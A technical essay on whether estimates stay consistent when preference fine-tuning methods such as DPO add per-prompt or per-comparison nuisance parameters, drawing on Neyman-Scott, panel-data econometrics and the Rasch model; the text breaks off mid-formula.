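# Per-prompt and per-comparison nuisance parameters in preference fine-tuning, and whether the estimates are consistent

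## Preference fine-tuning and the extra parameters that can be added to it

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model to give the kind of response people prefer. It comes after pretraining on large amounts of text and usually after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The data are comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response an annotator chose. The annotator may be a person or another language model. The training procedure uses these labels to estimate the fine-tuned model's weights. The estimate is consistent if it would converge to the right answer as developers collected more and more data.

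That question becomes harder when the method also fits a free parameter for every prompt, response or comparison. Several recent methods do this to account for annotators' mistakes or parts of the reward that the model cannot express. The number of such parameters grows with the dataset, and statisticians have known since 1948 that estimating them can move the other estimates away from their true values.

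### From comparisons to a loss

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

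The difference in reward between the two responses is the margin, written $\Delta$. A margin of 0 gives each response a 50% chance of winning, a margin of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a margin of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, state the assumptions about annotators that this formula requires. Each response has a fixed reward. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the reward of each response and picks the response with the higher total. For every prompt and pair, the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, which has a standard deviation of about 1.8. The annotator noise therefore sets the unit of reward, and a margin of 1 is a little over half a standard deviation of that noise.

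The formula can fit well in practice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) plotted how often its reward models picked the annotator's choice against the margin $\Delta$ they assigned. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ very closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

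Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley-Terry model in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model to the labels by maximum likelihood. Then they train the policy, which is the language model regarded as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses, to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

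Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the supervised model that training started from. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalized for departing from the reference.

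This second step has an exact solution, and direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, exploits it to skip the reinforcement learning. The derivation takes a few lines. For a single prompt, define

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

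The partition function $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting $\pi_r$ into the objective gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ does not involve $\pi$, and the KL term is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy. Taking logarithms of its definition and solving for the reward gives

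$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of the response to the reference model's. The second is a prompt constant, the same number added to the reward of every response to a given prompt. Nobody can compute it directly for a real language model, because the sum in $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response.

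Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only two possible responses, with true rewards 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and $\beta = 0.5$. Then $Z = (e^2 + 1)/2 \approx 4.19$, and the optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 0.88. The implicit rewards are 0.28 and −0.72, each lower than the true reward by $\beta \log Z \approx 0.72$. The margin between the two responses is 1 under both the true and the implicit rewards, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the better response is 73% with or without the constant.

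Since the constant cancels within a pair, DPO can put implicit rewards straight into the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Writing $\theta$ for the policy's weights and $y_w$ and $y_l$ for the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \sigma(\Delta_i), \qquad \Delta_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}.$$

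The derivative of $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$ is $-\sigma(-\Delta)$, so each comparison's contribution to the gradient is weighted by the probability of the opposite label under the current policy. At a margin of 1, that weight is 0.27. Adding a free offset of 3 to the margin reduces the weight to $\sigma(-4)$, or 0.018, about a fifteenth of its previous value. An extra parameter that explains a label can thus leave the comparison with little influence on $\theta$.

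### Parameters of interest, nuisance parameters and convergence

The parameters of interest are the shared weights $\theta$ that the fine-tuned model keeps or, in two-step RLHF, the weights of the reward model. A nuisance parameter is one that an analyst has to account for but does not want for its own sake, such as the rate at which annotators press the wrong button. An incidental parameter is a nuisance parameter attached to one prompt, response or comparison. In panel-data econometrics, which studies many people or firms over a few periods each, *Indirect Inference for Nonlinear Panel Models with Fixed Effects* (2022) similarly defines incidental parameters as nuisance parameters whose number grows with the number of units observed. A separate error rate for each comparison is incidental because every new comparison adds another one, whereas a single error rate for the whole dataset is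 not, since it can be estimated precisely from a million labels.

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the data grow without limit. Consistency requires identification, which means that different values of $\theta$ imply different distributions of the data. If two values imply the same distribution, no amount of data can distinguish them. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model judge that systematically favors long responses. Without unbiased human labels, collecting more of the judge's verdicts only yields a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

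*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that Bradley-Terry data leave the zero level of the reward arbitrary for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same optimal policy. Many settings of a neural network's weights compute the same function, so convergence of $\theta$ has to mean convergence of the policy that $\theta$ produces.

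Plain DPO has no incidental parameters. Let $p$ be the true probability that annotators prefer the first response in a pair, and let $\Delta$ be the margin the policy gives the first response over the second. Averaged over many labels, the loss for that pair is $-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$. Its derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, and exactly one policy within the model's reach gives every pair its true margin, DPO converges to that policy under the usual regularity conditions. Both conditions can fail. When no setting of the weights reproduces the true reward, there is no true $\theta$ in this sense, and one must first define which $\theta$ to estimate.

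The obvious way to handle incidental parameters is to estimate them together with $\theta$. Setting each nuisance parameter to its best-fitting value for a given $\theta$ leaves a function of $\theta$ alone, called the profiled loss. Joint training and minimizing the profiled loss give the same $\theta$, so the limit of joint training depends on where the profiled loss has its minimum as data accumulate. In the worst case, there is no unique minimum. If every comparison has its own unpenalized offset, a large enough offset can fit any label arbitrarily well under any $\theta$, so the profiled loss is zero everywhere and $\theta$ is not identified.

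A second approach avoids estimating the incidental parameters by using a conditional likelihood, which is the likelihood of the data given a statistic chosen so that those parameters drop out of the formula. The conditional likelihood keeps the information about $\theta$ that does not depend on them. Only some models have such a statistic.

### The shape of preference data

The damage incidental parameters can do depends on how many labels are available to estimate each one. Let $K$ be the number of labels per prompt, whether these are labelled responses or judgements. In widely used datasets, $K$ is small and often 1.

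*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is among the larger open datasets. It has 63,967 instructions, each with four responses drawn from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 scored the resulting 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The reported total is 340,025 pairs, a little over five per prompt out of a possible six. The pairs for one prompt are not independent evidence, since they all rest on the same four scored responses, and $K$ is 4. Much DPO-style training uses a smaller version. According to *Helpful or Safe?*, a widely used binarized release reduces the scores to one chosen-versus-rejected verdict per prompt, so $K$ is 1.

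HH-RLHF, the dataset that Bai and colleagues built at Anthropic, has one comparison per prompt ($K = 1$) by design. A crowdworker chats with a model and picks between two candidate replies at each turn. The prompt for each comparison is the conversation so far, so no two turns share a prompt, although a typical conversation supplies about four comparisons from the same worker. The paper describes roughly 162,000 comparisons, 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. The team left out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference and treated the rest as equal binary labels. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, so a single label is weak evidence about its own comparison.

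Some projects collect repeated labels. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required three to five independent annotators for each of 40,476 samples, with two responses per prompt. They kept the three annotations that agreed most with one another, dropped samples on which even those three differed widely, and averaged the rest into one score. Averaging improves the label, but the selection removes most of the disagreement needed to estimate a noise level for each comparison.

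MultiPref is better suited to such estimates because it has 10,461 comparisons over 5,323 prompts, with four labels per comparison, two from crowdworkers and two from experts. That makes about eight labels per prompt. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons. Jha also describes corpora that keep several annotators' separate labels as scarce. Even with MultiPref, *ResponseRank* (2025) draws one of the four annotations at random for each training comparison, to imitate typical RLHF data.

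Even four labels per comparison would not be enough to estimate each comparison's margin reliably. If the true margin is 1, four independent annotators will all agree about 29% of the time. Whenever they do, the maximum-likelihood estimate of that comparison's own margin is infinite, as it always is with only one label.

The relevant limit is therefore one in which the number of prompts grows and $K$ stays fixed. Datasets tend to grow this way. HelpSteer3-Preference has more than four times as many samples as its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference, with the same three to five annotators on each. This limit also suits the purpose of the data, because a fine-tuned model has to answer prompts that nobody has labelled, and only shared parameters carry over to them. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with the public arena that ranks chatbots, where 130 models met in more than 1.7 million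 comparisons. Each model had over 26,000 matches on average, so the arena can estimate a separate score for each one. Reward modeling typically has about $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, with each response appearing once, but estimating $N$ separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. Reward modeling is feasible because all the rewards come from one function with shared weights.

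Econometricians have long worked in the same setting, with people or firms in place of prompts and years in place of labels. *Individual and Time Effects in Nonlinear Panel Models with Large N, T* (2013) reports that estimators which fit a separate constant for each unit are inconsistent in this setting. As the number of units grows and the number of periods stays fixed, the estimates of the shared parameters converge to the wrong values.

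### Where a free parameter can enter

The Bradley-Terry model makes assumptions about annotators that might fail, and most of the proposed extra parameters relax one of them. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, reject the assumption that the noise has the same scale on every prompt, since people agree more readily about the sum of 1 and 1 than about the best American city to live in. They multiply the margin by a factor that depends on the prompt, which they compute from the spread of a model's output distribution rather than fit freely. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) learns a scaling factor for each comparison.

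Other methods use an offset, a free number $\delta$ added to the reward of one response or the margin of one comparison. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) adds offsets to responses because a policy with finitely many weights cannot express every reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) adds them to comparisons to account for corrupted labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses a reliability weight $w$, the probability that a label matches the true preference.

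A weight can change the probability of the observed label less than an offset can. At a margin of 1, a weight of 0.9 lowers that probability from 73% to 68%. No weight can move it outside the range from 27% to 73%, while an offset can move it anywhere between 0% and 100%.

| Parameter | One for each | Formula with the parameter included | Why someone would want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt constant $c(x)$ | prompt | reward $= \hat r_\theta(x,y) + c(x)$, where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward | To stand in for $\beta \log Z(x)$ in losses that use the reward of a single response |
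| Prompt temperature $\tau(x)$ | prompt | $\sigma\big(\Delta/\tau(x)\big)$ | Annotators agree more on some prompts than on others |
| Response offset $\delta(x,y)$ | response | $\sigma\big(\Delta + \delta(x,y_w) - \delta(x,y_l)\big)$ | To hold the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent |
| Comparison offset $\delta_i$ | comparison | $\sigma(\Delta_i + \delta_i)$ | To absorb an annotator's bias or error on one pair |
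| Reliability weight $w_i$ | comparison | $w_i\,\sigma(\Delta_i) + (1-w_i)\,\sigma(-\Delta_i)$ | To discount a doubtful label ($w_i = \tfrac12$ makes it uninformative) or reverse a flipped one ($w_i = 0$) |

The question for every row is what the estimate of $\theta$ converges to if developers estimate the extra parameter along with $\theta$, and prompts accumulate while $K$ stays fixed. The estimate may converge to the true value, or to a wrong value that more prompts will not correct. Where the profiled loss is flat, the data do not determine a limit, and the trained policy depends on the penalty, the starting point and when training stops.

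## Why estimating one parameter per prompt can bias the shared ones

The problem first came up in the physical sciences, where researchers often measure many things a few times each. *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations* (Neyman and Scott, 1948) considers a single instrument that measures a long series of quantities, each only a few times. The researchers want to know the instrument's precision, which is the same for all the measurements. To estimate it by maximum likelihood, they also have to estimate every quantity, so each new quantity adds another unknown. Neyman and Scott introduced the term "incidental" for such unknowns and called the shared parameters "structural".

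### One variance and many means

Suppose there are $N$ units and $K$ measurements of each. Measurement $x_{ij}$ of unit $i$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$, which differs between units, and variance $v$, which does not. The maximum-likelihood estimate of $\mu_i$ is the unit's own average $\bar x_i$, and the estimate of the variance is

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(x_{ij}-\bar x_i)^2.$$

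With $K = 2$, the average lies halfway between the two measurements. Each measurement is $|x_{i1}-x_{i2}|/2$ away from it, so unit $i$ contributes an average squared deviation of $(x_{i1}-x_{i2})^2/4$. The difference between two independent measurements has variance $2v$, so the expected contribution is $2v/4 = v/2$. As the number of units grows, $\hat v$ converges to half the true variance. The same calculation for general $K$ gives a limit of $\frac{K-1}{K}v$.

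The error arises because the fitted mean is always at least as close to the data as the true mean is. If the true value is 20 and the instrument reads 21 and 23, the average squared deviation is 5 from the true value but only 1 from the fitted mean of 22.

In this example, dividing by $N(K-1)$ instead of $NK$ is enough to give a consistent estimate. Neyman and Scott granted this but thought it beside the point, because the corrected estimate is no longer the maximum-likelihood one, and they wanted to show that maximum likelihood, which people applied almost automatically, could fail in this setting. They did not claim that it always fails, or say by how much. Greene (2004), in *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator of limited dependent variable models*, complains that later writers often cite Neyman and Scott's paper as if it had established a general bias.

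### Why more units do not help

Adding units reduces the random scatter of $\hat v$ but not its bias, so a larger dataset makes the wrong estimate look more certain. If the true variance is 1 and $K = 2$, the estimate from 1,000 units is about 0.50 with a standard error of 0.022, which puts the true value 22 standard errors away. With 100,000 units, the standard error falls to 0.0022 and the true value is 224 standard errors away.

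Each added unit brings its own unknown mean and only $K$ measurements with which to estimate it. Newey (2007), in *Nonlinear Models in Panel Data*, compares this to measurement error: the estimate of each unit's parameter stays random however many other units there are, and in most nonlinear models this randomness does not average out. Arellano and Hahn (2006), in *Understanding Bias in Nonlinear Panel Models*, give the general form. With $K$ fixed, the estimate converges to some value $\theta_K$, and for smooth likelihoods

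$$\theta_K = \theta_0 + \frac{B}{K} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{K^2}\right),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the true value and $B$ depends on the model. In the variance example $B = -v$, and the remaining terms are zero.

The bias therefore shrinks as the number of labels per unit, $K$, grows. To be negligible, it must be small relative to the standard error, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{NK}$ for $N$ units. The ratio of bias to standard error grows like $\sqrt{N/K}$. For a dataset the size of UltraFeedback, with about 64,000 prompts and $K = 4$, $\sqrt{N/K}$ is about 126. According to *Second-order corrected likelihood for nonlinear models with fixed effects* (Sun, 2016), confidence intervals from the uncorrected estimate are reliable only if $N/K$ tends to zero. This would require labels per prompt to grow faster than the number of prompts, but in preference datasets the reverse happens.

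Linear models mostly avoid this problem. *Panel Data* (Chamberlain, 1984) gives the example of farms whose output depends on labor and unobserved soil quality. Fitting a separate constant for each farm by least squares is equivalent to subtracting each farm's average output and average labor before the regression. This cancels the soil constant, so the estimated effect of labor converges to the true effect even with two seasons per farm. Similarly, if annotators gave numerical scores equal to the reward plus a prompt constant plus noise, least squares with a free constant per prompt could recover a reward that is linear in its parameters, though it would still understate the noise variance by half when $K = 2$. Even in a linear model, the estimates are biased if each outcome depends on the previous one, as would happen if annotators' scores drifted toward their previous score.

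### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Most preference labels are binary, and the cancellation does not carry over. Suppose an application shows users single responses and records a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users rate some prompts generously whatever the response, so the developers add a free constant $\alpha_x$ for each prompt:

$$P(\text{up} \mid x, y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) + \alpha_x\big).$$

Suppose every prompt has two rated responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, so $K = 2$. Suppose also, for now, that the margin $\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ is the same on every prompt, as it might be if $y_1$ always came from a better model. The probability of a thumbs up is then $\sigma(a + \Delta)$ for $y_1$ and $\sigma(a)$ for $y_2$, where $a = \alpha_x + r(x,y_2)$ is free because $\alpha_x$ is.

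In 1973, Erling Andersen solved the equivalent problem for people observed in two periods. Arellano (2003) works through it in *Discrete choices with panel data*. For a given $\Delta$, the best value of $a$ depends on the two ratings.

- If both are thumbs up, raising $a$ without limit pushes the probability of both ratings to 1. The log-likelihood approaches 0 for every $\Delta$, so the prompt has no influence on the margin. The same holds for two thumbs down, with $a$ falling without limit.
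- If only $y_1$ gets a thumbs up, the log-likelihood is $\log\sigma(a+\Delta) + \log\sigma(-a)$. Its derivative in $a$ is $\sigma(-a-\Delta) - \sigma(a)$, which is zero at $a = -\Delta/2$. The log-likelihood there is $2\log\sigma(\Delta/2)$.
- If only $y_2$ gets a thumbs up, the best value is again $a = -\Delta/2$, and the log-likelihood is $2\log\sigma(-\Delta/2)$.

Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of prompts on which only $y_1$ or only $y_2$ won approval. The profiled loss is then

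$$-2\big[\,n_1\log\sigma(\Delta/2) + n_2\log\sigma(-\Delta/2)\,\big],$$

and it is lowest where $\sigma(\hat\Delta/2) = n_1/(n_1+n_2)$, or equivalently $\hat\Delta = 2\log(n_1/n_2)$.

It remains to find the limit of $n_1/n_2$. For a prompt with any constant $a$, the ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\frac{\sigma(a+\Delta)\,\sigma(-a)}{\sigma(a)\,\sigma(-a-\Delta)} = e^{a+\Delta}\,e^{-a} = e^{\Delta}.$$

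Each prompt's constant cancels, so $n_1/n_2$ converges to $e^\Delta$ however the constants vary between prompts. The fitted margin $\hat\Delta$ therefore converges to $2\Delta$, twice the true margin.

If the true preference for $y_1$ is 75%, the odds are 3 to 1 and the margin is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. Among 1,000 prompts with exactly one thumbs up, $y_1$ receives it in about 750. The fitted margin is twice the true one, $2\log 3 = \log 9$, or about 2.20, which corresponds to a preference of 90%. A true preference of 60% would be estimated as 69%, and one of 90% as almost 99%.

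The fitted constant causes this by placing the point of even odds midway between the two responses. Each rating then depends on only half the margin, so the model can reproduce the observed 75% only if half the margin equals $\log 3$. The likelihood also treats the two ratings as independent evidence, although on a prompt with exactly one thumbs up, the first rating determines the second.

With the logistic curve, the estimate converges to exactly twice the true value, whatever the constants are. Chamberlain extended Andersen's argument to other symmetric noise distributions and found that the limit generally depends on how the constants are distributed, though it is still twice the true value if they are all zero. Greene credits Cheng Hsiao with another derivation of the doubling and Jason Abrevaya with extending it to logit models with more general explanatory variables, still with two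 observations per unit.

### What a doubled margin does to the policy

In a language model the margin differs from prompt to prompt, but the profiling step works one prompt at a time and goes through unchanged. Suppose the developers use the implicit reward for $r$, so that the free constant also takes in $\beta\log Z(x)$. Each prompt with one thumbs up and one thumbs down then contributes $-2\log\sigma(\Delta_i/2)$, where $\Delta_i$ is the policy's margin for the approved response over the other. Apart from the factor of 2 in front, this is the DPO loss with every margin halved. Since the implicit margin is $\beta$ times a difference of log ratios, halving it is the same as replacing $\beta$ with $\beta/2$. If the model can represent the result, the policy converges to

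$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{2r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of the responses unchanged, but it moves the policy too far from the reference model. In the earlier example of two responses with rewards 1 and 0, equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy chose the better response 88% of the time. With doubled rewards, it chooses that response 98% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference rises from 0.33 to 0.60. The value of the original objective falls from 0.72 to 0.68. The loss here is small, and the policy is still much better than the reference model, which scores 0.50.

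Developers who choose $\beta$ by trying several values might never notice the inflation, since doubling $\beta$ would cancel a uniform doubling. But the inflation is not uniform if some topics have more ratings per prompt than others. The policy would behave as if $\beta$ were half its set value on a topic with two ratings per prompt, and about 10% below it on a topic with ten. It would depart furthest from the reference model on the topics with the fewest ratings per prompt.

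Checking average predicted probabilities may not reveal the error either. Newey reports simulations of a probit model, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one, with 100 units and four observations of each. The estimated coefficient averaged 1.42 when the true value was 1, yet the estimated average effect on the choice probability was almost exactly right. The policy depends on the margins, so the inflated coefficient would still affect it.

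### More than two ratings per prompt

Psychometricians studied larger values of $K$ for tests. In the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, a person answers an item correctly with probability $\sigma(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})$. This is the thumbs-up model with people in place of prompts and test items in place of responses. It would describe an experiment in which the same $K$ chatbots answer every prompt and users rate each answer. Joint maximum likelihood, also called unconditional maximum likelihood, estimates everyone's ability together with the item difficulties. De Gruijter (1986), in *The Bias of an Approximation to the Unconditional Maximum Likelihood Procedure*, notes that Andersen first demonstrated this method's bias for two items and that nobody had obtained exact results for more than two.

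The standard approximation is that joint estimation inflates the margins by a factor of $K/(K-1)$. A short calculation shows where this comes from. Let the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$ be small and add up to zero, and consider the prompts on which exactly $t$ of the $K$ responses got a thumbs up. If all the rewards were zero, each response would be among the approved ones with probability $t/K$. Let $c = \frac{t}{K}\big(1-\frac{t}{K}\big)$. To first order in the rewards, the true model and the jointly fitted model give response $j$ the following chances of approval:

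$$\text{true: } \frac{t}{K} + c\,\frac{K}{K-1}\,r_j, \qquad\qquad \text{fitted: } \frac{t}{K} + c\,\hat r_j.$$

The true model has the extra factor because the total is fixed at $t$, so one response can gain approvals only if others lose them. In the fitted model, the $K$ ratings are independent given the prompt's constant. Matching the two expressions gives $\hat r_j = \frac{K}{K-1}\,r_j$ for every $t$.

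The factor is exact for $K = 2$ at any margin, but for larger $K$ it is exact only in the limit where the responses are equally good. For example, suppose three responses have rewards of 1.10, 0 and −1.10, so that users prefer each to the next with probability 75%, and the prompt constants are symmetric around zero. Solving the joint equations numerically gives a margin of 1.75 between neighboring responses instead of 1.10. The margin is therefore inflated by a factor of 1.59 rather than 1.5, and the estimated preference probability is 85% instead of 75%.

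Greene's simulations show the same pattern. He generated data from a logit model with 1,000 units and two explanatory variables, one continuous and one binary, each with a true coefficient of 1. He fitted a free constant for each unit and repeated the experiment 200 times for each group size.

| Labels per unit ($K$) | $K/(K-1)$ | Greene's average estimate, continuous variable | Greene's average estimate, 0/1 variable | What a true 75% preference becomes under $K/(K-1)$ |
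|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.03 | 90% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.67 | 84% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.32 | 80% |
| 8 | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 78% |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 77% |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 76% |

Raising the number of units from 100 to 1,000 did not reduce the bias. Greene also found that the estimated standard errors were too small in every model he tried, which makes the biased estimates look even more reliable.

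Psychometricians disagreed about whether $K/(K-1)$ is accurate enough to base a correction on. *Conditional Versus Unconditional Procedures for Sample-Free Item Analysis* (Wright and Douglas, 1977) recommended multiplying the joint estimates by $(K-1)/K$. At the time, Andersen's consistent alternative was impractical for tests with more than 10 or 15 items. *Consistency of Rasch model parameter estimation* (Van den Wollenberg, Wierda and Jansen, 1988) found that the bias depends on both the number of items and the distribution of their difficulties, and concluded that correcting for it was practically impossible. Their *Correcting Unconditional Parameter Estimates in the Rasch Model for Inconsistency* argued that the simulations behind the correction contained a puzzling assumption. A reply, *The Efficacy of Unconditional [Joint] Maximum Likelihood Bias Correction*, accepted the algebra but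 argued that practitioners need only a correction that is accurate enough.

The two positions are compatible for long tests. *Accuracy of Rasch model item parameter estimation* reports Wright and Douglas's later argument that the correction removes most of the bias when there are more than 20 items. Preference datasets have far fewer labels per prompt than that. In the example with three responses, multiplying by 2/3 reduces the overestimate of the margins from 59% to about 6%. Adding more prompts would not remove the remaining error.

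The bias does not change the ranking of the items at any $K$, provided every unit has a label for every item. Joint estimation matches each item's predicted number of successes to the observed number, so an item with more successes always gets a better score. The statistician Shelby Haberman proved that joint estimation also estimates the margins consistently when the number of items grows along with the number of people. According to *Accuracy of Rasch model item parameter estimation*, the key requirement is that the probability of a perfect or zero score approaches zero. Two ratings per prompt are far too few to meet this requirement. With $\Delta = \log 3$ and $a = 0$, half of all prompts would get two matching ratings, and so a perfect or zero score.

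### Harmless, biased or not identified

Adding incidental parameters can have three different consequences for the shared ones, and they call for different responses.

An incidental parameter is harmless if the estimate of $\theta$ still converges to the true value, as in the farm regression. In another example, from Neyman and Scott, several laboratories measure the same physical constant with different and unknown precision. Fitting a separate variance for each laboratory leaves the estimate of the constant consistent under mild conditions. But the estimate is inefficient if the laboratories took different numbers of measurements, because maximum likelihood gives too much weight to those with few, whose precision is hardest to estimate. Neyman and Scott found this inefficiency more surprising than the bias in the variance. Incidental parameters can also bias one estimate much more than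 another. Greene simulated the tobit model, a regression in which all values below zero appear as zero. With two observations per unit, the estimated coefficients averaged 0.99 and 1.08 and the estimated standard deviation of the noise averaged 0.64, though the true value of all three was 1.

The shared parameters are biased but identified when the joint estimate converges to the wrong value even though the data determine the right one. Thumbs-up ratings with $K = 2$ are an example. The ratio $n_1/n_2$ converges to $e^\Delta$, so $\log(n_1/n_2)$ is a consistent estimate of the margin, and the joint estimate is wrong only because it doubles this value. Chamberlain, in *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data*, proposed a conditional likelihood as a general remedy for such cases, with groups of siblings and repeated observations of the same person in mind. Where no such likelihood exists,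 approximate corrections can reduce the bias.

The direction of the bias varies from model to model. In Greene's simulations of truncated regression, which discards values below zero, the coefficient estimates were too small, averaging 0.89 and 0.74 with two observations per unit. In a model of durations, one coefficient estimate was too small and the other too large. There is also no general method for separating the two kinds of parameter. Neyman and Scott knew of none, and Greene, citing a 2000 survey by the econometrician Tony Lancaster, notes that only a few models permit a change of variables that separates them.

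The shared parameters are not identified in the thumbs-up model when each prompt has only one rated response ($K = 1$). An equal and opposite change in $\alpha_x$ can offset any change in $r_\theta(x,y)$, leaving the probability of a thumbs up unchanged. No estimator can recover the reward from these data without another assumption, such as a penalty on the constants $\alpha_x$ or a known distribution for them.

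The distribution of the noise can determine whether the shared parameters are estimated with bias or cannot be identified. Arellano describes a 1992 result by Chamberlain for two observations per unit, a free constant for each unit, and bounded explanatory variables, one of which indicates whether an observation is the first or the second. If the noise has a known distribution other than the logistic, the data cannot identify some values of the shared parameters. With logistic noise, the constants cancel and the shared parameters are identified as long as the explanatory variables vary enough. The Bradley-Terry model assumes logistic noise mostly for convenience, but once every prompt has its own constant, that assumption can determine whether the margin is recoverable.

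## How pairwise comparison removes a constant for each prompt

Thumbs-up data with two rated responses per prompt are enough to identify the margin, but estimating it jointly with a constant for each prompt gives twice the true value. The conditional likelihood gives the correct margin without estimating the constants, and it has the same form as the loss used in reward modeling and DPO.

### Conditioning on the number of approvals

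Take a prompt with constant $\alpha_x$ and two responses with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$. Since $\sigma(t) = e^t/(1+e^t)$ and $\sigma(-t) = 1/(1+e^t)$, the two ways of getting exactly one thumbs up have probabilities

$$P(\text{only } y_1) = \frac{e^{r_1+\alpha_x}}{D}, \qquad P(\text{only } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_2+\alpha_x}}{D}, \qquad D = (1+e^{r_1+\alpha_x})(1+e^{r_2+\alpha_x}).$$

Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the probability that $y_1$ is the approved response, given that exactly one is. Both $D$ and $e^{\alpha_x}$ cancel:

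$$P(\text{only } y_1 \mid \text{exactly one}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2).$$

The constant affects how often a prompt gets exactly one thumbs up, but not which response gets it. The conditional likelihood is the product of these probabilities over the prompts with one rating of each kind, and its negative logarithm is

$$-\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{\text{up}}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{\text{down}})\big).$$

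In the earlier example, $y_1$ won 750 of the 1,000 prompts with a single approval. This loss is lowest where $\sigma(\hat\Delta) = 0.75$, which gives $\hat\Delta = \log 3$, the true margin.

Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2025), in *Binary choice logit models with general fixed effects*, credit Rasch with introducing the method for educational tests in 1960 and Chamberlain with adapting it to econometrics in 1980. Between those dates, Andersen proved that the estimates are consistent under suitable conditions. The method works because the number of approvals is a sufficient statistic for $\alpha_x$, which means that the distribution of the ratings given that number does not depend on the constant.

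The same holds for more than two responses. Write $u_j = 1$ if response $j$ gets a thumbs up and 0 otherwise. Charbonneau (2017), in *Multiple fixed effects in binary response panel data models*, gives the general formula, which for $t$ approvals among $K$ responses is

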